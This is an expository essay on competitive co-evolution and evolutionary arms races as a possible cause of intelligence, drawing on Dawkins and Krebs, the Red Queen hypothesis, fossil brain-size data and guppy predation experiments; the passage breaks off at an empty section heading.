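# Competitive co-evolution as an explanation of intelligence, from Dawkins' arms races to artificial agents

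## What an evolutionary arms race is and why it might produce intelligence

An evolutionary arms race is a series of adaptations and counter-adaptations in which each side's improvement creates selection for improvement on the other side. The usual example is predators and prey, but parasites and hosts, rival males, and neighbouring trees in a forest can also run such races. The zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs set out the idea in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), and Dawkins developed it for general readers in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The comparison is older, though. Hugh Cott, who wrote a classic book on animal coloration, described a "great evolutionary armament race" between hunters and hunted in 1940.

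Arms races are a form of co-evolution, in which each of two or more parties changes the selection acting on the others. A predator that can guess which way its prey will turn eats more than one that cannot. Its descendants catch more of the predictable prey, so less predictable prey leave more offspring, and predators then need to guess better still. Repeated often enough, this could produce clever animals even if neither the climate nor the food supply favored cleverness. Dawkins thought he saw something like this in fossils, where the brains of carnivores and of the herbivores they hunted both grew over millions of years. Other researchers have looked for the effect in living animals or tried to produce it among evolved robots, digital organisms and learning programs.

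### The loop between cheetahs and gazelles

Dawkins begins with an animal whose only problem is the weather. If a place stays hot and dry for a hundred generations, the animals there become about as well suited to heat and drought as small changes can make them, and they stop evolving in that respect. If the temperature then falls, selection favours longer coats until it rises again and shorter coats become better. Changes in the weather therefore cause further evolution, but in no lasting direction.

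An animal's enemies, unlike its climate, evolve in response to it. Slow or conspicuous gazelles get eaten more often, so genes for speed, quick reactions and concealment spread, and the average gazelle becomes harder to catch. A cheetah that would have fed well on the gazelles of an earlier age now goes hungry, while cheetahs with faster legs or keener eyes raise more cubs. Gazelles then face better hunters, and the cycle repeats. Dawkins writes that, for gazelles, improving cheetahs are like a climate that steadily gets worse, whereas a real climate has no such tendency. In a 1979 passage reproduced in *101 evolutionary arms races and life* (Wadhawan, 2013), Dawkins and Krebs had already argued that a lineage, or line of descent, can evolve in one consistent direction because its surroundings include other evolving lineages.

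An evolutionary arms race runs over many generations, not the seconds of a single chase, as genes for better equipment accumulate in both predator and prey. In *The Solar Economy*, an excerpt from his 2009 book *The Greatest Show on Earth*, Dawkins adds that a gazelle may gain more from outrunning the slowest member of its herd than from outrunning the cheetah. An arms race between species therefore works partly through competition within each species.

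Dawkins also qualified this account. Progress can stall or reverse for long stretches, and it may be too slow to notice within recorded history. Most species have several enemies at once, and these may harm each other. Cattle eat grass, but they also eat the weeds that would otherwise crowd it out, so the grass in a meadow can be better off with cattle even though each blade would be better off uneaten.

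Both sides in an arms race get better equipped, but neither necessarily becomes more successful. Dawkins gives the example of a guided missile and the radio device that jams it. After years of engineers improving both, the machines are far more sophisticated, but the share of missiles that hit may be the same as at the start. In its purest form, the idea predicts no change in success rates at all, so one cannot tell from a steady rate of kills whether a long arms race is under way or nothing is evolving.

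### Two ways of sorting races

Dawkins and Krebs classified arms races by whether the sides pursue the same end and whether they belong to the same species. A race is symmetric if the sides pursue the same end and asymmetric if they pursue different ends, as predator and prey do. They give more examples of some of the four combinations than of others.

| | Between species | Within a species |
|---|---|---|
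| Asymmetric | Cuckoos and the birds that raise their chicks | Queen and worker ants, over how to divide investment among the young |
| Symmetric | Probably unimportant, because competitors diverge | Males competing for mates |

Symmetric races between species can weaken over time. Two species that compete for the same food can each gain by switching to something else, and the pressure between them drops as they diverge. Forest trees, Dawkins's standard example of a symmetric race, fit this pattern less easily because trees of many species all need the same sunlight. Even so, *Evolutionary Conflict* (2018), a review by the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann, lists tolerance of shade as the counter-strategy to growing tall. Members of the same species usually have less room to diverge. Dawkins and Krebs suggested that contests between males might help explain Cope's Rule, the tendency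 of lineages to evolve larger bodies, and might even drive some lineages extinct.

Dawkins expected asymmetric arms races to produce more complex designs than symmetric ones, and he used weapons to explain why. If one country builds a 2-megaton bomb, its enemy builds a 5-megaton bomb, and the first country responds with a 10-megaton bomb. This race only makes the bombs more powerful. A missile jammer, however, has to exploit particular details of a particular missile, and the next missile has to get around that jammer, so both designs become more complex. His biological example is bats and their prey. Bats hunt by echolocation, the insects they hunt have elaborate hearing, and some moths emit ultrasound that seems to put bats off.

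Dawkins based this argument on analogy and did not compare the complexity of many symmetric and asymmetric races. The argument fits trees and bombs better than it fits animals that watch each other. Two males competing for the same mate have the same goal, but if each does better by anticipating the other, their tactics can become as closely matched as a missile and a jammer. The competitive version of the social intelligence hypothesis, the claim that dealing with members of one's own group selected for intelligence, depends on symmetric races being able to produce tactics this closely matched.

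### Costs, stakes and the ways races end

Cheetahs and gazelles have not gone on getting faster until they broke the sound barrier. Dawkins's explanation is economic. Whatever a cheetah spends on leg muscle it cannot spend on milk for her cubs, and at some point a slightly slower cheetah with one more cub leaves more descendants. Trees face the same sort of budget, and here a small made-up formula helps. It is an illustration only, with invented numbers. Let a tree's fitness be

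fitness = b(own height − rivals' height) − (c/2)(own height)²

where b is the gain from each unit by which the tree overtops its rivals and c sets how steeply the cost of a trunk rises. Growing slightly taller brings in b per unit of height and costs c times the height already reached. Selection therefore favours taller trees until those two are equal, which happens at a height of b/c.

If b = 4 and c = 0.5, and every tree starts at height 0, a mutant of height 1 scores 4 − 0.25 = 3.75 against 0 for its neighbours, so its type spreads. Once every tree has height 1, none is taller than its neighbours and each scores −0.25, slightly worse than at the start. Taller mutants keep spreading in this way until every tree has height 8. Each tree then scores −16, because growing the trunk subtracts 16 and no tree has a height advantage. A tree of height 7 or 9 would score −16.25, so no tree can do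 better by changing alone, although all would do better if all were short.

If b is halved to 2, selection stops at height 4, where the trunk lowers fitness by 4. If two sides of one contest have these two values of b, the side that gains less from each unit of lead stops at half the other's height and stays behind.

The formula shows escalating fitness losses but leaves out true reciprocity, in which the value of a further improvement depends on what the opponent has become. The rivals' height lowers a tree's fitness but doesn't affect where selection stops, so these trees would reach a height of 8 even against rivals that never evolved.

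Dawkins and Krebs based their life-dinner principle on unequal stakes and named it after a fable of Aesop's. In the fable, the rabbit outruns the fox because it is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Losing the chase ends a rabbit's chances of breeding, but not necessarily a fox's. Selection should therefore act more strongly on rabbits, and prey should end up ahead in the arms race.

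It took a surprisingly long time for anyone to check this with a proper model. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, found that the conclusion holds only under certain conditions. In their first model both animals can die of background causes, prey can also die in attacks, and predators can also die of hunger, at a rate that climbs as their hunting success falls. Selection is stronger on the prey only when

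s < (a × p)² × (predators ÷ prey) × (predator background mortality ÷ prey background mortality)

Here s is the predator's sensitivity to starvation, a is the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time, and p is the share of attacks that succeed. A low s corresponds to the life-dinner principle, since it means a predator can survive failed attacks. The ratio of prey to predators also matters. With one attack per unit of time, half of them successful, and equal background mortality, the threshold for s is 0.25 if predators and prey are equally common. It falls to 0.025 if there are ten prey for every predator, because an individual rabbit then seldom meets a fox, while every fox has to keep meeting rabbits. Dawkins named this the rare-enemy principle in 1982, and it works against his earlier life-dinner principle.

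A second model by McLean and colleagues lets running speeds evolve, with the faster animal winning each encounter. Chases select for speed most strongly when the two species are evenly matched. This selection weakens for both species when one pulls ahead, because a little extra speed then rarely changes who wins. Where prey greatly outnumber predators, the predators usually end up faster. The models leave out the disadvantages of being fast and include only one species on each side, so they do not represent a real savannah, but they weaken the case for any general rule that prey must be faster.

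Dawkins and Krebs listed four possible outcomes of an arms race. One side may drive the other extinct. One side may reach its best possible state, which keeps the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a shared local optimum, as flowers and bees perhaps have. The two sides may also cycle forever. By 1986 Dawkins thought that few races were likely to be in progress at any given moment of geological time, and that living animals are mostly the end-products of past races.

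### The Red Queen

The American biologist Leigh Van Valen reached a related idea by studying extinction. In 1973 he reported that, within many groups of organisms, a species' chance of dying out did not depend on how long it had already existed. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, describes this pattern as exponential decay, in which N₀e^(−λt) of an original N₀ species remain after t million years, where λ is the chance of extinction per million years. Van Valen proposed that adaptation does not make a species less likely to die out over time because other species adapt too. He named the idea after Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

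Palaeontologists soon disputed the extinction law, and some give more weight to changes in the physical environment, a view known as the Court Jester model. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) used a simple evolutionary game with three species and found that all three adapted continuously in only a very small minority of outcomes. This leaves the looser idea that a lineage may have to keep adapting just to hold its place against others that also adapt. This idea differs from an arms race, though people often equate the two, because a lineage can hold its place by repeatedly returning to earlier adaptations.

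Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, divide the process into three modes:

- In the fluctuating mode, parasites adapt to whichever type of host is common. Rare types escape, become common in their turn, and the parasites follow. Gene frequencies swing back and forth. Freshwater snails and their parasitic worms seem to behave like this.
- In the escalatory mode, the result depends on which side has more of something, as with the poison of certain newts and the resistance of the garter snakes that eat them. Each side gains by exceeding the other. This is the arms race proper.
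- In the chase mode, the victim gains by becoming different and the exploiter by catching up, and there are many directions in which to run. The cones of lodgepole pines and the bills of the crossbills that open them are an example.

Pairs of species can also switch between modes. In one laboratory experiment that Brockhurst and colleagues describe, a bacterium and a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) escalated for a long time and then began to fluctuate, apparently because further resistance would have harmed the bacterium too much. The same pair escalates in a rich liquid medium but fluctuates from the start in soil.

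A theory of intelligence may not need escalation, even though escalation is the only mode of co-evolution that pushes a trait steadily in one direction. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) reports more intelligent behaviour among digital prey in a chase that did not escalate.

### Opponents revived from a pond

If success rates can stay flat throughout a race, another test is needed to show whether either side has improved. Dawkins described a test that would match predators from one era with prey from another. The more modern animals should "run rings round" the older ones, though he wrote that this was "not an experiment that can ever be done".

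For some species it can. Water fleas lay dormant eggs that sink into the mud, and one of their bacterial parasites leaves durable spores there. Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues, in *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), took two cores of sediment from a shallow pond in Heverlee, Belgium, and cut the cores into two-centimetre slices. Each slice covered two to four years, and the oldest was up to 39 years old. They hatched water fleas and recovered parasites from the slices, then exposed the fleas from each layer to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above. These parasites came from the fleas' past, present and near future. Biologists call this a time-shift test.

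On average, 65% of the fleas became infected when they met parasites from their own time, compared with 55% for past parasites and 57% for future ones. Contemporary parasites beat past ones in 10 of 13 comparisons and future ones in 11. Under steady escalation, future parasites would have infected best and past ones worst. Instead, the parasites became worse at infecting old types of host as they adapted to new ones. This is local progress, meaning improvement against present opponents, without global progress, which would be improvement against opponents in general.

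The overall effect of the time shift only just reached the usual threshold of significance. It was clearer in the experiment with three parasite samples per layer than in the one with a single sample, where it was not significant on its own. A simulation of fluctuating selection reproduced the pattern when its output was averaged over roughly as many generations as a layer of mud contains. At a finer time scale, parasites from the near future did best in the same simulation, so the thickness of the layers can determine what kind of race an experimenter appears to see.

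The share of hosts infected showed no net trend over the years, but later parasites produced more spores and reduced their hosts' fertility more. Decaestecker and colleagues mention that parasites isolated with one standard set of hosts had shown no rise in spore production, which fits adaptation to particular hosts better than a general escalation in power. They left the mechanism open. Either way, one trait can cycle during a race while another rises, so whether the parasites improved depends on which trait one measures.

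### Five steps from a race to intelligence

Explaining intelligence through arms races like the one between cheetahs and gazelles requires five separate claims. The first two are needed to show that there is a lasting race, the next two to show that it leads to something worth calling intelligence, and the fifth to show that the race is a main cause.

1. Adaptation is reciprocal. Prey may evolve in response to predators that never change, and Queller and Strassmann point out that many studies of rapid evolution look at one party only. There are good cases of the real thing: phages that evolved against evolving bacteria moved twice as far from their ancestor, genetically, as phages whose bacterial opponents were held still. But the loop can also break. If better predators thin out the prey, encounters become rarer and the survivors may gain little from better defences. Brockhurst and colleagues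 expect lasting co-evolution mainly where selection is about equally strong on both sides. That is common between hosts and parasites and less so between predators and prey, unless the prey are dangerous.

2. The race continues without stopping or cycling. Brain tissue costs energy and materials, so a race in brains can reach its b/c like any other and halt there. Cycling is the other danger, and it turns up readily in simulations of pursuit and evasion. Sheer duration does not help. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals 70 Million Years of Host-Parasite Genetic Arms Race* (2024) describes work by a team under Dieter Ebert, one of the scientists behind the pond study, on a contest that may have run for 70 million years. The process in question is one in which hosts and parasites keep changing and neither gets ahead.

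3. Better use of information wins over armour, speed or numbers. Queller and Strassmann distinguish ten kinds of power in evolutionary conflicts, among them size, weapons, timing and strength of numbers as well as information. Much of the fastest racing seems to take place far from the brain. By one estimate they cite, proteins that interact with viruses account for 30% of the adaptive changes in the part of the human protein set that mammals share. The best argument for information is speed. An animal that learns can change its tactics within a lifetime, and a new shell takes generations. Humans have largely beaten their predators in this way, since no lion can evolve a reply to guns and traps in time. That shows what a great deal of intelligence can do, though, and says little about whether the first small increase would have paid better than longer legs.

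4. The ability transfers, meaning that it is of use in tasks other than the contest in which it arose. Cuckoos give reason for doubt here. Dawkins and Krebs remarked on how good the cuckoo's hosts are at detecting its eggs and how bad they are at detecting its nestlings. Selection built a fine discriminator for one task, and it did not carry over to the next one in the same nest. There is also some tension with the argument for asymmetric races, because a jammer tuned to the details of one missile may be useless for anything else. Transfer seems likelier when opponents are varied or keep changing their tactics, so that a fixed response soon fails.

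5. Competition matters more than other causes. Squirrels have fairly large brains for their size, and Dawkins suggested that planning leaps and routes through branches might be the reason. Monkeys that eat fruit or insects have larger brains for their size than monkeys that eat leaves, which could reflect the difficulty of finding food, although he added that metabolic rate might matter more. The first four steps could all be true while competition remained a minor contributor.

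### What researchers measure as intelligence

Testing these claims requires choosing something to measure, and the choice depends largely on what evidence is available. For fossils, there is little to measure besides the size of the braincase. Large animals need large brains partly to run their bodies, so researchers often use the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is brain size divided by the brain size expected for an animal of that body size. An EQ of 1 is average for the reference group, such as mammals. Humans score about 7, squirrels 1.5, rats 0.8 and hippos 0.3. Dawkins warned that this does not necessarily make humans 23 times as clever as hippos, and that the method of calculating expected brain size is open to dispute. Brain size also gives no direct evidence of what an animal could do with its brain.

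Researchers can count how often a robot or digital organism reads its sensors, or check whether its behaviour changes when they disconnect the sensors. These measures come closer to testing the claim about information, but a simple reflex also uses a sensor. Memory is a somewhat stronger sign of intelligence, since an agent with memory can respond to things it can no longer sense. But memory isn't sufficient either. The vertebrate immune system remembers past infections and responds better the next time, and few people would call it intelligent.

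The remaining option is to measure success at a task, such as catching prey, solving a maze or winning a game. This is the most direct measure, but also the easiest to misread in an arms race. A predator's success can stay level while its ability doubles if the prey improve as fast, and it can rise because the prey got worse. To separate a competitor's ability from its opponent's, an experimenter has to hold the opponent fixed, bring back old opponents as in the pond, or set a problem that never came up in the race.

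## Fossil brains of carnivores and their prey

Dawkins thought that fossils occasionally reveal the successive stages of an arms race. His main example was the growth of brains in carnivores and the herbivores they hunted. He took this pattern from Harry Jerison, an authority on brain evolution and author of *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence* (1973).

### From a skull to an EQ

Brains do not fossilize, but a mammal's brain nearly fills its braincase, so the cavity preserves the brain's size and rough shape. Sometimes sediment fills the skull and hardens into a natural cast. Otherwise researchers make a cast from latex or plaster, or scan the skull with X-rays and build one on a computer. The cast, called an endocast, is slightly larger than the brain was because membranes, blood vessels and fluid also took up room. Dawkins describes how researchers check the method by treating a modern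 skull as if it were a fossil, estimating the brain's size from a cast, and comparing the estimate with the real brain. He thought the results were good enough to trust Jerison's figures, despite the guesswork.

Jerison then corrected for body size with the formula

EQ = E / (0.12 × P^(2/3))

where E is the weight of the brain and P the weight of the body, both in grams. The bottom half of the fraction is the expected brain weight, based on living mammals. With an exponent of 2/3, an animal eight times heavier than another should have a brain four times heavier. Jerison chose 2/3 on theoretical grounds. Surface area grows as the 2/3 power of volume, and he thought of the brain as making a map of the body's surface.

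Jerison (2025), in *Digitized endocasts and brains*, gives the figures for two animals of similar weight that lived about 58 million years apart:

- *Arctocyon*, an early mammal from 58 million years ago, had a brain of 7.14 g and a body of 16,144 g. The body weight to the power 2/3 is about 639, so the expected brain is 0.12 × 639 = 76.7 g, and the EQ is 7.14 / 76.7 = 0.09.
- A fossil coyote from about 30,000 years ago had a brain of 97.85 g and a body of 15,000 g. The same steps give 608, an expected brain of 73.0 g and an EQ of 1.34.

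The coyote's brain was almost 14 times heavier than that of *Arctocyon*, though its body was slightly lighter. *Arctocyon* belonged to an extinct order, so comparing the two illustrates the calculation but does not trace a single line of descent.

Body weight is the less reliable of the two measurements, because researchers usually have to estimate it from bones. If *Arctocyon* weighed half as much as estimated, its EQ would rise by 59%, to 0.15. That would barely narrow the gap between it and the coyote, but an error of this size could easily hide or reverse the difference in EQ between a hunter and its prey. Jerison died while the 2025 paper was in review, and his co-authors could not trace the sources of all his body weights or tell how he had handled broken casts.

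### Jerison's series and the restarting races

In Jerison's fossil series, both carnivores and herbivores tended to have larger brains for their body size over time. At any given time, the carnivores tended to have larger brains for their size than the herbivores they hunted. The early members of the series were mostly from archaic groups, the creodonts (meat-eating relatives of today's carnivores) and the condylarths (early hoofed mammals). Martin and Isler (2010), in *The Maternal Energy Hypothesis of Brain Evolution*, note that Jerison's averages rose while the spread around them widened. Some living mammals, particularly certain insect-eaters, still have brains about as small for their size as those of early placental mammals.

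Dawkins read this as an arms race, "or rather a series of restarting arms races". He found the parallel with human weapons especially pleasing, because the brain is an animal's on-board computer and electronics was perhaps the fastest-moving part of weapons technology. The restarts matter because he expected most races to stop, so a single one could hardly have lasted through the whole fossil series. But restarts would produce a long upward trend only if each new pair of lineages began with brains roughly as large as the last pair's had become. Newcomers might need large brains to establish themselves among the large-brained animals already there, but that claim would need its own evidence.

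The carnivores also led only on average. In Jerison's 2025 dataset, the early dog *Hesperocyon*, from 32 million years ago, has an EQ of 0.75, well above the 0.28 of *Bathygenys*, a small hoofed mammal from a few million years earlier. Sabre-toothed predators from the dog's time score only 0.31 to 0.39. By 10 million years ago, a three-toed horse, *Cormohipparion*, scores 1.07, ahead of a large bear-like hunter, *Hemicyon*, at 0.88. A horse from the last ice age scores 1.08 and a dire wolf 0.81. These are single specimens, but the horses are hard to reconcile with the idea that the hunter always has the larger brain for its body size.

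Later work on carnivores has mostly confirmed that their brains grew. Leonard Radinsky prepared many of the casts that Jerison later scanned. According to Martin and Isler, the additional evidence in his 1977 and 1978 papers again showed smaller relative brain sizes in creodonts and the earliest true carnivores. This supports Jerison's claim that brains grew but does not establish why. Radinsky (1980), in *Endocasts of Amphicyonid Carnivorans*, followed one extinct family, the bear-dogs, from about 35 to 10 million years ago. Their brains grew relative to their bodies, and the neocortex, the layered outer part of the forebrain, expanded and became more folded. Martin and Isler also describe a 2007 study of the branch of carnivores that includes dogs, bears, seals and weasels, which found that relative brain size rose separately in all the branch's major groups, except possibly skunks, with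 a marked jump about five million years ago.

The relative size of the neocortex is a second measure, and it doesn't depend on body weight. A groove called the rhinal fissure marks the neocortex's lower edge and shows up on endocasts, so researchers can measure the share of the cortical surface above it. That share was 22% in *Arctocyon* and 67% in the fossil coyote. Jerison reports that the average across the mammals in the 2025 dataset rose from about 20% some 60 million years ago to about 50% today. Some primates reached about 80% within the past 10 million years.

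The paper states that its analysis did not correct for shared ancestry. This matters because related species are not independent evidence. If one ancestral dog evolved a large neocortex and ten descendant species inherited it, an uncorrected analysis counts ten cases of enlargement instead of one. The average can then rise just because one large-brained group split into many species. Jerison's co-authors kept his older methods so that readers could compare the results with his earlier work, and they asked others to reanalyse the data.

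### Ten million years without a lead

Jerison had few skulls from the Paleocene, the ten million years that followed the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues, 2022) filled much of this gap with CT scans of newly discovered fossils from New Mexico and Colorado. It added 34 scans, half from the Paleocene and half from the Eocene, the next epoch, and used a version of EQ that takes ancestry into account.

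As mammals spread into ways of life that the dinosaurs had left vacant, their bodies at first grew faster than their brains. Paleocene mammals therefore had smaller brains for their size than mammals that had lived alongside dinosaurs. Relative brain size rose only in the Eocene, when several groups independently evolved larger brains, including carnivores, primates, rodents and both of the main living orders of hoofed mammals. The neocortex and small lobes that help control eye movements grew most, while the parts that handle smell did not grow as much.

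Bertrand and colleagues also compared diets, and for the Paleocene they could not distinguish the relative brain sizes of meat-eaters and omnivores, taken together, from those of plant-eaters. Relative brain size rose in both groups in the Eocene, and only then did the meat-eaters and omnivores pull ahead. This contradicts the idea that hunters were ahead from the beginning. If hunting and escaping were enough to start an arms race in brain size, it should have been visible within the ten million years of the Paleocene.

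The delay fits a more limited version of Dawkins's idea, in which the race began once competition became severe. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that brains grew as ecosystems filled up and competition intensified, but they inferred this from the timing and did not measure how strongly species competed with each other. Competition in a crowded ecosystem also includes hunters competing for the same food and grazers competing for the same grass, and neither involves a predator improving in response to its prey.

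### Changes in bodies and in the yardstick

EQ is a ratio, so it can change without any change in the brain. If the fossil coyote's descendants shrank to half its weight and their brain size stayed the same, their EQ would rise from 1.34 to 2.13. Selection would have favoured smaller bodies, but the rise in EQ alone could be mistaken for evidence of selection for intelligence.

Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, showed how common this problem is. They compared brain and body sizes in 107 extinct and 1,311 living species and found 30 different relations between the two across the family tree. Changes in body size often drove the shifts between these relations. Among carnivores, seals and their relatives are a clear example, as their bodies vary far more in size than their brains do, probably because living partly in water changed the selection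 on their bodies.

Many of these shifts changed the slope, meaning how steeply brain size rises with body size. Smaers and colleagues put it at 0.51 in the earliest mammals, 0.58 in most carnivores, 0.39 in bears and 0.23 in seals, and conclude that EQ comparisons are fair only between groups with similar slopes. The choice of slope can change whether predator or prey has the higher EQ. Suppose a hoofed animal weighs eight times as much as its predator and has a brain 3.5 times as heavy. Jerison's exponent of 2/3 predicts a brain four times as heavy, so the predator has the higher EQ. With an exponent of 0.51, the expected ratio is only 2.9, so the prey has the higher EQ.

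Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, propose a simpler account, in which a single curve fits all mammals and brain size rises more and more slowly as bodies get larger. They think much of the apparent variety in slopes comes from fitting straight lines to this curve. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, extended this to 4,679 species, from insects to whales. Their best straight line predicts a 12 kg brain for a sperm whale, whereas the curve predicts about 7 kg and the real brain weighs about 7.8 kg. If they are right, a straight line overestimates the expected brain size of very large animals and so understates their relative brain size. The error would most affect prey that outweigh their predators, so part of the carnivores' lead in relative brain size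 may come from the straight-line formula.

In their 2024 study, Venditti and colleagues also reconstructed changes in brain size along a family tree of 1,504 species. They found a lasting trend towards larger relative brains in only three orders: primates, carnivores and rodents. Hoofed mammals showed no such trend. In carnivores, brain size had increased on an unusually large share of the branches compared with body size, so shrinking bodies are unlikely to explain the trend. This bears directly on Dawkins's reading, because brains seem to have grown on only one side. The prey may have responded with speed, size or herding, but then the fossils would not show a race in brains.

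Reconstructing ancestors from an evolutionary tree can mislead when it leaves out fossils. Martin and Isler cite a study of the dog, bear and weasel branch in which living species alone suggested an ancestor of 10 to 50 kg. Adding 367 fossil species lowered the estimate to 1 to 5 kg. Both main orders of hoofed mammals did evolve larger brains in the Eocene, so they may have had an early burst of brain growth that never became a sustained trend.

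Larger brains do not always hold more nerve cells, either. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* compares the number of nerve cells in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Cats, dogs, hyenas and lions had about as many for the size of their cortex as the hoofed animals that large carnivores typically eat, although hunters might be expected to need more to outsmart large prey. A golden retriever had more than a lion or a brown bear, even though some of these larger animals had a cortex up to three times the size.

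### Foxes on islands and hunters with large ranges

Living carnivores let researchers compare brain size with an animal's living conditions. The Channel Island fox lives on six islands off California and is about two-thirds the size of its mainland relative, the gray fox. Biologists have often expected island mammals to evolve relatively small brains, because islands tend to have less food and fewer predators. Schoenberger, Wang and Edmands (2025) tested this in *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox* by filling the braincases of 287 skulls from the two species with tiny glass beads and measuring the beads' volume.

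The foxes had a higher EQ than gray foxes on five of the six islands. Their EQ was lower only on San Nicolas, the most isolated island and the second smallest, where Schoenberger and colleagues suggest that scarce resources made a large brain too hard to sustain. The higher EQs fit the example of the shrinking coyote, since the foxes' bodies became much smaller and their brains did not shrink to match. Selection may have protected the brain, or it may simply have acted mainly on the body. The researchers also estimated body weight from the width of a joint at the back of the skull, so any change in that joint's proportions would alter the EQ. The comparison still shows that a carnivore's relative brain size can rise on islands, where the usual theory predicts a fall, but it covers only foxes and cannot show whether their prey changed as well.

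Michaud, Toussaint and Gilissen (2022), in *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size*, studied relative brain size in 174 species of land carnivores. For the 124 species with enough data, they tested 13 possible influences, including environment, social life and reproduction. The best model for carnivores as a whole used only two of these. Relative brain size was larger in species whose individuals have large home ranges, and smaller in species that occupy a large part of the world. Together, these two factors explained 12% of the variation in relative brain size. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a large brain helps an animal cope with a particular environment but uses too much energy when a species has to colonize new ones.

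The home-range explanation overlaps with the arms race, even though remembering a large territory is a problem of geography. *Why big brains?* found a link between home range and the size of the cerebellum in carnivores, and suggests that a large range may reflect the difficulty of finding herds that travel. If so, prey would have helped to select for larger brains in their hunters. An arms race would also require the herds to have evolved new ways of moving in response to cleverer hunters, and a correlation with home range cannot show that.

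### Why parallel growth is not enough

Any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other. Martin and Isler give the example of a report that authors whose surnames come later in the alphabet receive fewer citations. Fewer surnames begin with the later letters, and once other researchers allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant.

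Several things, including a changing climate, could have enlarged the brains of carnivores and hoofed mammals without either side responding to the other. Anglia Ruskin University's summary of work by Smaers and colleagues, *Study shows how mammals evolved bigger brains*, links a cooling of the climate some 30 million years after the dinosaurs died out to shifts in the brains and bodies of seals, bears, whales and primates. Martin and Isler favour an explanation based on the energy that mothers can supply, because most of a mammal's brain grows before weaning. By their estimate, metabolic rate and length of pregnancy together account for about 30% of the differences in relative brain size between species. Longer pregnancies or more energy supplied through the placenta could have allowed larger brains in both predators and prey. Living in groups could also have contributed, since sociality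 and relative brain size tend to change together in both carnivores and hoofed mammals. The brains of primates and toothed whales grew too, although neither group took part in the contest between land carnivores and hoofed mammals.

A trend can also arise because some species outlast others. University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes a study by Eric Abelson of 224 carnivore species over the past 40 million years. Those with larger brains for their body size were less likely to go extinct, except among the very largest species. The average carnivore brain could therefore have grown because small-brained species died out, even if no surviving lineage changed. The large-brained species might have lasted longer because they hunted better, or because they coped better with droughts or new kinds of food.

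To support an arms race, the fossils would have to show hunters' brains growing in response to earlier growth in their prey's brains, and the reverse. That requires knowing which species ate which, and dating their changes precisely enough to put them in order. It would also help to find places where either the predators or the prey were different. South America, an island continent for most of this time, offers a rough comparison. In Jerison's dataset, two of its native hoofed mammals from about 15 to 18 million years ago, *Adinotherium* and *Homalodotherium*, have EQs of 0.38 and 0.35, and a marsupial predator of the same age, *Borhyaena*, has an EQ of 0.42. All three EQs are closer to those of many northern mammals from 30 to 40 million years ago than to those of the horse and bear-like hunter from 10 million years ago.

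This is what one would expect if an arms race had stalled on one continent and continued on another. But three specimens are a very small sample, and the South American animals also differed from the northern ones in ancestry, climate and perhaps metabolism. To separate these causes, researchers need to change the predators and keep everything else the same, which they can do with small living fish.

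## Guppies bred for brain size and exposed to predators

Biologists have studied guppies, which are small freshwater fish, for decades in the mountain streams of Trinidad. Waterfalls there keep most large predatory fish out of the upper reaches, so neighbouring guppy populations face very different dangers. Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and others at Stockholm University bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. They could then put both kinds in the same water with the same predator and count the survivors.

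### Selecting for larger and smaller brains

Researchers can weigh a guppy's brain only after killing the fish, so they have to let it breed first. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) describes a breeding experiment that started with three separate populations of 75 pairs each. The researchers waited until the pairs had produced at least two broods, then killed the parents, weighed their brains and compared each brain with the weight expected for a fish of that length. They bred the next generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest and the smallest brains for their length, which produced three large-brained lines and three small-brained lines.

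After two generations, relative brain size differed by about 9% between the large-brained and small-brained lines. Body size did not change, so the difference came from the brains and not from shrinking bodies, which can also raise EQ. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that the gap had reached 15.4% by the fifth generation, with an 11.9% difference in the number of nerve cells. The large-brained fish had done better in earlier learning tests, but in this paper's test, which repeatedly switched the correct choice, brain size did not predict the fish's learning strategy.

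### Thirteen weeks with a pike cichlid

For the survival experiment, Kotrschal and colleagues divided a large ring-shaped tank into six artificial streams, each with gravel, a current, deep water and shallows where a large fish could not hunt. They marked adult guppies with coloured tags and put 800 into each stream, with equal numbers of each sex and of large-brained and small-brained fish. None of the guppies had met a predator before.

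The fish spent the first six weeks alone, and about 99% of them survived. The researchers then added one pike cichlid, a predatory fish that ambushes and stalks guppies, to each stream. They counted the guppies every week until average survival had fallen to about half or less in all four groups, which took another 13 weeks. By then, the estimated survival rates were:

| | Large-brained | Small-brained |
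|---|---|---|
| Females | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Males | 38.3% | 40.0% |

Large-brained females were about 15% more likely than small-brained females to be alive at the end, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. In a second analysis, which used all the weekly counts, they survived 13.5% longer. Brain size made no detectable difference to males. The evidence that larger brains helped females is stronger than the evidence that brain size affected the sexes differently, because the difference between the sexes was statistically significant only in the first analysis.

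Hunger and old age are unlikely explanations. The fish had almost as much food as they could eat, and large-brained and small-brained females had survived equally well before the predators arrived. The lines also swam equally fast. Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that colour cancelled out the benefit of a larger brain in males. Large-brained males are more colourful, and predators see bright guppies more easily. This is plausible, but the experiment could not separate the effects of colour and brain size.

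The researchers replaced one pike cichlid that hid and hardly ate, and gave extra food to another that was killing guppies twice as fast as the rest. Both kinds of guppy shared every stream, so a predator that killed unusually few or unusually many guppies would have affected both.

### What the larger brains might be doing

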